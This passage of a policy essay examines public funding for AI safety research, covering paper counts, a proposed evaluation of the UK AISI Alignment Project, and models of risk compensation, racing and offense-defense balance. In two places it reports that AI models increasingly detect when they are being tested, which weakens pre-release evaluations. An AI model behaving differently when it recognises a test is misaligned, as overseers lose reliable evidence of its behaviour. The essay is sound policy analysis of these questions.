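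Authors also adopt fashionable labels. A researcher who once wrote about "explaining image classifiers" can describe similar work as "interpretability for AI safety", and a language model given only the title and abstract will tend to classify the work by its new label.

Research can also keep its safety label after companies adopt it for commercial reasons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it, began partly as safety research, but AI companies now use it to make chatbots helpful. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that the number of papers on this and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Alignment training is the second-largest safety topic in the conference count, with 457 papers, and companies had good reason to pay for many of them.

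Raw totals are even less reliable now that AI helps people write papers. Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, according to its announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. In October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Counts before and after the cap won't be fully comparable, because a productive safety group may publish the same research in fewer papers or post some of it elsewhere.

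Growth in the total number of papers explains little of the rise in safety papers at the conferences, though. If safety's share had stayed at its 2023 level, the 2025 conferences would have had about 187 safety papers, 86 more than in 2023, but the actual increase was 643. Safety became a more popular subject or a more popular label, but public money may not have been the cause.

Even a very successful grant programme could have no noticeable effect on these totals. If each of the Alignment Project's 60 projects led to two extra conference papers over two years, that would add 60 papers a year, about 6% of the 999 safety papers at the two 2026 conferences. The number of safety papers rose by more than 240 between 2025 and 2026, with one 2026 conference still to come.

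More papers don't necessarily mean safer systems either. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often detect when they are being tested. The research may have prevented a worse decline, but counting papers can't show whether it did.

### Did the Alignment Project attract newcomers?

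The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for 60 awards, which shows that many researchers are willing to work on alignment if someone pays them. The number of applications doesn't measure how many teams changed direction, though. Some applicants must already have been working on alignment, and others may have rewritten an existing plan to suit the call. A short application also takes only a few days and doesn't commit applicants to doing the work.

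UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* called for expertise from researchers "who may have never considered this topic before", but AISI doesn't appear to have published how many applicants or winners were new to the topic.

The three projects that AISI chose to describe give mixed evidence. LawZero was already an AI safety organisation, so its grant didn't bring it into the field. Bergemann and Morris are economists, and applying their work to AI control appears to be a change of subject. Silverstein and Ganguli will test a training method that Silverstein had already helped to develop. The grant may have turned that work towards alignment, or it may have paid for the next step in an existing project with a new justification.

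AISI could answer much of this question with the applications it already has. It could look up each lead researcher's papers from the previous five years and count anyone with none on AI safety or security as a newcomer. It could then estimate how far each person's research had shifted by using Myers's method, which compares the words in a call with those in earlier abstracts.

AISI should count newcomers separately among applicants, shortlisted teams and winners. If they were half the applicants but only a tenth of the winners, the programme would be attracting new people but rejecting most of them. That might be justified if their proposals were worse, but longer grants or an experienced partner might help more of them succeed.

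### A feasible test

A better test would spend three years following researchers who narrowly won or narrowly missed funding. AISI rejected 41 of the 101 shortlisted proposals, and the best of the rejected proposals were probably almost as good as the weakest winners. Many of the projects last up to two years, so the study would leave about a year for results to appear. If it began with the awards in February 2026, it would end in early 2029.

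1. AISI would give an independent evaluator the reviewers' scores and the final decisions.
2. The evaluator would select the teams closest to the line on each side and check that their earlier work was similar.
3. For three years, the evaluator would record what every team worked on, including the rejected ones.
4. Experts who didn't know which teams had won would judge whether the work was about AI security and how useful it was.
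5. The evaluator would compare the two groups, allowing for any remaining difference in their scores.

The simplest outcome to compare is whether teams complete their proposed projects. Suppose 19 of the 20 teams just above the funding cutoff do, compared with 12 of the 20 just below it. The grant raised the completion rate from 60% to 95%, so about one grant in three paid for a project that would not have been completed without it. At an average of £450,000 per grant, each additional project would cost about £1.3 million (£450,000 ÷ 0.35). That could still be good value, and a grant might also make a project larger or faster. The cost per additional project would still be much more informative than the number of projects funded.

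The effect of grants on what people study would be harder to detect. If the share of work that concerns AI security varied across researchers with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the study would probably detect only effects of at least 27 points with 20 researchers in each group, but could detect an effect of about 12 points with 100 in each. AISI would therefore need to combine several programmes. It expects to run other academic grants, and DARPA and NSF could use the same design.

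The shortlist allows a second comparison, with many more applicants just below the line, though being shortlisted doesn't guarantee a grant. If half the shortlisted teams near the line won funding, and that group as a whole did six points more security work than teams that just missed the shortlist, the effect of a grant would be about 12 points. This assumes that being shortlisted had no effect of its own, but shortlisted teams also spent four weeks improving their plans with an AISI researcher, which might have kept some of them interested in alignment even after rejection.

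The evaluator would need five kinds of data.

| Data | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, decisions and reasons for any exceptions | Find comparable teams near the line | AISI and its co-funders |
| Full proposals, including rejected ones | See which projects went ahead anyway | AISI |
| Papers and software from five years before the application to three years after | Measure changes of subject | Publication databases and public code |
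| Other grants, jobs and abandoned projects | See what replaced the grant and what the team gave up | Grant databases and a short yearly survey |
| Ratings of each team's best work | Measure usefulness as well as quantity | Reviewers who don't know who won |

Much of the public data already exists. CSET's *Spurring Science* used Dimensions, a database that links grants and publications, to study US government grants for AI from 2017 to May 2023. The survey would still be necessary because no publication database records which projects teams dropped to make room for new ones.

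The programme may also affect rejected teams. Suppose a foundation had planned to support a winning team, learns of its public grant, and gives the money to a rejected team instead. Both teams then do security research, so comparing them makes the grant appear to have achieved nothing, even though it freed money for the second team. The evaluator could ask foundations about such cases, but would probably miss some.

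Exceptions to the scores are a bigger danger. If a board moves a proposal above the line because it knows the team is unusually determined, the winners will differ from the losers in ways the scores don't show. In a future round, AISI could avoid this by funding the clearly best proposals, rejecting the clearly weak ones, and drawing lots among those it couldn't confidently rank. With 40 such proposals and money for 20, a lottery would cost no more in grants than choosing by fine differences in score.

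AISI would need to plan the study before the next round opens. Rejected teams have little reason to answer questions for three years, so the application form could ask for their consent and the evaluator could pay them for their time. Paying 40 teams £500 a year for three years would cost £60,000, or about 0.2% of the Alignment Project's £27 million.

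## Can paying for defensive research backfire?

A study like this could show whether grants lead to more security research, but more security research doesn't always make AI safer. Developers may respond to better safeguards by taking greater risks, and attackers may learn from published findings. The money may also draw people away from more useful work, or give politicians an excuse not to pass a law. These effects will probably cancel part of a subsidy's benefit, but they would outweigh it only under fairly specific conditions.

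### Do better safeguards encourage more risk?

Economists call it risk compensation when people respond to a safety improvement by behaving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 1975 study by Peltzman in which drivers largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving less carefully. The post suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback may have had a similar effect in AI, because more reliable models made companies more comfortable releasing capable ones.

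Suppose the risk of an accident is proportional to

speed of development ÷ safety knowledge.

If public research doubles safety knowledge and development speed stays the same, the risk halves. If developers work 1.5 times as fast, the risk still falls by 25% (1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75), but if they work 2.5 times as fast, it rises by 25% (2.5 ÷ 2 = 1.25). The research backfires only if speed grows by a larger proportion than knowledge.

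Would a developer really speed up that much? In the forum post's model, a company chooses how capable to make its AI, *C*, given the amount of safety work, *S*. It avoids catastrophe with probability e^(−*C*/*S*). If it succeeds it gains *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The company therefore maximises

e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*),

and its best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if that is negative. With *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, it chooses *C* = 1 and the chance of catastrophe is 39%. Doubling *S* to 4 leads it to choose *C* = 3, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 53%. Safety work has made each extra bit of capability less dangerous, so the company takes much more of it.

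This result depends on the company having a lot of room to speed up. If something held *C* at 1, doubling the safety work would cut the chance of catastrophe from 39% to 22%. According to the post, risk compensation will probably be only partial in most cases, partly because it takes time. One reader replied that AI companies were holding back very little for safety's sake, so safety research had little restraint to remove. The main uncertainty is how much more dangerously a company would act if it worried less, which outsiders cannot easily observe.

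### What competition adds

Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and co-authors have modeled the same problem with competing developers. In their models, "performance" is how capable a system is, which raises its developer's chance of winning the race, and "safety" is the system's chance of avoiding a disaster. A developer usually has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

In one of these models, described in Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a breakthrough makes systems safer at every level of performance. Each company can then take a little more risk to get ahead of its rivals, and together they may compete away the entire benefit. They can't do this if extra performance is already prohibitively expensive. Safety research therefore helps most reliably when companies are so careless that they are already going as fast as they can.

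Total risk can rise in this model, but only if the safety improvement works at all levels of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers that combination highly unlikely in practice.

Cheap computing is a more plausible way for a subsidy to do harm. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance (*X*ₚ) and safety (*X*ₛ):

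*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ)

Here *p* is performance and *s* is the odds that the company avoids causing a disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive the company is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly extra computing improves safety and performance, respectively. θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. Doubling the computing used for both safety and performance multiplies the company's odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(α − θβ). When the competitors are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β.

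For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the chance of avoiding disaster starts at 80% (odds of 4 to 1). Doubling all computing lowers that chance to about 77% if θ is 1.5, but raises it to about 83% if θ is 0.5. Nobody knows the value of θ for advanced AI, and it probably differs from one danger to another. Still, the model is a good reason not to count general computing subsidies or ordinary research tax relief as safety policy.

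Subsidizing a safety-conscious company can also backfire. In a model by Jensen and colleagues, a subsidy to a company only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety, because the rivals cut corners to keep up. A subsidy large enough to put one company far ahead makes disaster very unlikely, since that company no longer has to hurry. But few governments would want to give one company such a lead, and the result doesn't hold if the company values speed for its own sake. The findings come from solving the model for many sets of values, not from a general proof. They apply to subsidized computing that a company can use for anything, not to grants that pay only for safety work.

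Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, illustrates partial compensation with a model in which three companies race through a period of rapid progress with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and nobody changes speed, that chance falls to 63%. But the companies raise the share of computing they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements that Gan tested, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the benefit. The 75% is an assumption taken from another group's scenario, and Gan chose the model's sensitivity to competition so that companies would start at 50%. The calculation therefore shows that faster racing could cancel a substantial part of the benefit, but it doesn't establish how large that part would be.

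In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in the game were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. A game can't reproduce the stakes or the internal checks of an AI company, but the finding supports the models' assumption that competition itself leads people to take risks.

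Governments may behave in the same way. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. Making the riskiest version somewhat safer can tempt states that were holding it back to use it, though it reduces the danger if they are such bitter rivals that they would have used it anyway. An AI weapon that rarely misidentifies its target could be more dangerous overall than one so unreliable that no army would deploy it.

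### Can the findings help attackers?

A researcher who shows how a safeguard fails also tells attackers where to look. The usual answer is to fund research that helps defenders sooner or more than it helps attackers. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose speeding up technologies that reduce a risk and, where possible, delaying those that increase it. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

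*Differential Technology Development* divides helpful technologies into three groups. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does for a power station. A defensive technology protects against it, and a substitute reduces the need for it. In AI security, a training method that teaches agents to ignore hidden instructions would be a safety technology. A system that repairs vulnerable software would be defensive, and a simple program that does an agent's job without access to anyone's email would be a substitute.

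The approach works only if a funder can predict what a technology will do and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. Predicting who benefits is relatively easy for hardware that keeps a model's weights encrypted. It is much harder for interpretability, because a tool that locates the part of a model responsible for refusing dangerous requests could help someone strengthen or remove that part.

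The amount of funding can matter as much as the subject. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines simple models of invasions and of cyberattacks on software flaws. In these models, growing investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently have the same chance *f* of finding any one of them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, on average 100 × *f* × (1 − *f*).

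| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

A public programme that gave both sides a tool raising *f* from 10% to 50% would nearly triple the number of usable flaws, while a tool that raised *f* to 99% would nearly eliminate them. Funding only the weaker tool could therefore be worse than funding nothing, unless defenders get the tool first.

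The calculation also assumes that defenders repair flaws as soon as they find them. Real projects are slower, and 26 of the flaws that one AI Cyber Challenge team found are still unrepaired. Paying volunteers to repair them might do more for security than paying for a better search tool.

The argument applies less well to flaws in AI models. A model doesn't have a fixed set of weaknesses, and retraining it to remove one may introduce another. If its weights are public, the developer also can't repair copies already downloaded. Greater investment may therefore never favour the defender as clearly as it does for ordinary software.

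### Can safety research mostly improve capability?

Research can also speed up AI development without helping any attacker. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many AI safety tests rose closely with the models' general ability and the computing power used to train them. A company could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

Such a test can still be useful despite the correlation, because a more capable model may really make fewer dangerous mistakes. But the company would have trained that model anyway, so a grant that rewards the higher score pays for nothing new. If the grant helps fund the training, it also speeds up the race. *Safetywashing* recommends defining safety research by goals that researchers can separate in the data from general progress.

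A funder could apply this by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its general ability. If models of similar ability average 72 points on a test and the funded one scores 75, the funder would credit the research with three points, even if last year's model scored 60.

The 2024 results apply to the models and tests of that time. Testing has since become harder because models more often detect that they are being tested. A more capable model could therefore score well because it behaves better or because it has detected the test, and adjusting for general ability wouldn't fully separate these explanations.

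Some useful safety research will improve capability whatever the funder does. In Gan's separate model of how a company divides its computing, a regulator fixes the share for safety before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. Committing early does little harm in that model unless safety work also advances capability. A funder that refused every project with this side effect would exclude much interpretability research, so it is better to judge whether the side effect is large compared with the gain in safety.

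### What would the money and the researchers have done otherwise?

Suppose Matrix, the imaginary AI company, plans to spend $40 million on security research, and the government then pays universities $10 million for work that Matrix can copy. If Matrix had planned the same work, it can cut its own budget to $30 million and be just as well protected. This crowding out wastes the government's $10 million, but it does active harm only if Matrix spends the savings on something dangerous, such as making its models more capable before it can control them.

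Matrix can make this saving only if the public results arrive in time, suit its own models and closely match the work it had planned. A university's new defence for AI agents might meet all three conditions. A general theory of how agents behave in groups probably wouldn't, and it could lead Matrix to spend more by giving its engineers something to build on. Moretti and colleagues found that public defence research attracted private money, which is reassuring about total research, but their study didn't separate security work from work that made products more powerful.

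Free computing power creates the same problem inside a company. If a government lends chips to Matrix for safety research, Matrix can move its own safety team onto them and give the team's old chips to the capability team. A rule limiting the borrowed chips to safety work wouldn't prevent this.

Scarce researchers are a more immediate worry than scarce money. Suppose a grant programme hires ten people, each of whom would produce one unit of useful safety work a year. Eight of them leave other safety jobs where they were producing 1.5 units each. The programme gains ten units and loses twelve. In general, it does harm when

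share of recruits from other safety work × value of their old work relative to the new > 1.

Here that is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. If only three of the ten had come from other safety jobs, the programme would have gained 5.5 units, and any recruits from capability teams might also have slowed the race slightly.

The supply of researchers varies by subject. The 800 applications to the Alignment Project suggest that many people could do some kind of safety research. But very few have published on control, so a large new programme on it would at first have to recruit from a very small group.

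The people best able to supervise newcomers are likely to be the scarcest. If a government laboratory hires a university's only specialist in attacks on AI agents, the university may also lose the four doctoral students that person would have trained, although the laboratory might later train people of its own. A count of researchers hired in the first year would not show this loss.

### Would a subsidy replace a law?

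Companies much prefer subsidies to binding rules. A government that announces $100 million for AI security can appear to have dealt with the problem, and the companies that receive the money can cite it when they lobby against regulation. The funding doesn't change their reasons for taking risks, because it doesn't make them pay when their products fail. Users bear most of that cost, as Vagle argues in *Cybersecurity and Moral Hazard* (2020).

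Gan applies the racing model to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each company still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

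Raising every company's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. A binding rule that sets the best common limit on capability research lowers it to 6%, but that limit is only 0.06% of computing, which is close to a ban. If the rule could delay progress by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%. A politically realistic rule might therefore reduce the risk only a little more than a very large increase in safety research would.

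The objection also assumes that the subsidy makes a law less likely. Suppose a subsidy would cut the chance of a serious accident by two percentage points, a law would cut it by ten, and the two effects add up. The subsidy does harm on balance only if it lowers the law's chance of passing by more than 20 percentage points (2 ÷ 10). Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed its tax credit to a Congress whose majority had almost no interest in new AI rules, so a law had little chance of passing even without the credit. A subsidy is more likely to do harm when a strong bill is close to passing and its opponents offer the subsidy as an alternative.

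Governments can both enforce rules and buy research, as the EU's AI Office does. Sandbrink and colleagues describe favouring protective technologies as "not a substitute" for wider governance. The combination is attractive because, in the forum post's model, doubling safety work nearly halved the chance of catastrophe when capability stayed fixed but raised it when the company could respond freely.

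Some research also supports subsidies. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Han and co-authors in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development both reduced risk under some conditions, but only the taxes could go too far and hold back useful innovation.

Laws also have gaps. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority can enforce the rule. The data centres used to train the largest AI models meet the first condition, but demand for AI is enormous and no single authority governs every developer. Defensive research will still be necessary for systems that laws don't reach.

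### What safeguards would cost

A funder can reduce each of these dangers, but usually by giving up some speed, openness or money.

| Danger | What the funder could do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developers use safer methods to go faster | Favour methods that protect systems already in use over those that make a riskier system acceptable | Companies are more likely to pay for such work themselves, and future systems get less attention |
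| Attackers use the findings | Pay for repairs as well as discoveries, and warn developers before publishing | Fewer new studies, and users don't learn of the danger at once |
| Research mainly improves capability | Reward only safety gains beyond those that general ability predicts | Needs results from many comparable models, and may miss benefits that are hard to measure |
| A company cuts its own security budget | Make aid depend on the company maintaining that budget | Needs audits, and encourages relabelling |
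| Grants take people from better safety work | Expand gradually, and pay for training and supervision | Several years pass before the field grows much |
| A subsidy replaces a law | Put the money and the rules in the same bill | The bill is harder to pass, so researchers may get nothing |

Review before publication needs the most careful design. Suppose attackers would find a weakness in 12 months anyway, and developers would need a month to repair it. Publishing today exposes users during the repair, while telling no one delays that month of exposure until next year. Telling the developers privately and publishing after the repair avoids the exposure in both cases. But if the developers ignore a private warning, publication may be the only way to make them act, so the delay before publication should have a fixed limit.

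The reviews take little staff time. If a programme produced 60 papers a year and two experts spent a day on each, the reviews would take 120 working days, or about half of one person's year. Delay is the bigger problem, because other defenders can't use a result they haven't seen. A quick first check could release harmless papers within days and keep the full review for the few that describe a usable weakness.

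The reviewers also need limits, especially when AI companies help pay for the fund, because a company could call a finding dangerous when it is merely embarrassing. The funder could require written reasons for any delay, keep companies with a stake in the result off the panel, and let the researchers appeal.

Withholding safety improvements is harder to justify. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a small improvement until the technology is much safer, because sharing it earlier could tempt someone to deploy something dangerous. Delay could make sense for a weapon that no army has yet fielded, but millions of people already use AI agents, and it would leave them unprotected to prevent dangerous deployments that may never happen.

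Openness about capabilities also has mixed effects. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can calm a race or intensify it, depending partly on how far apart the rivals turn out to be. A grant that requires a company to publish a defence could let the company withhold details of the unreleased model used in testing. Other researchers would find the result harder to check, so the funder might have to pay an independent team to repeat the test inside the company.
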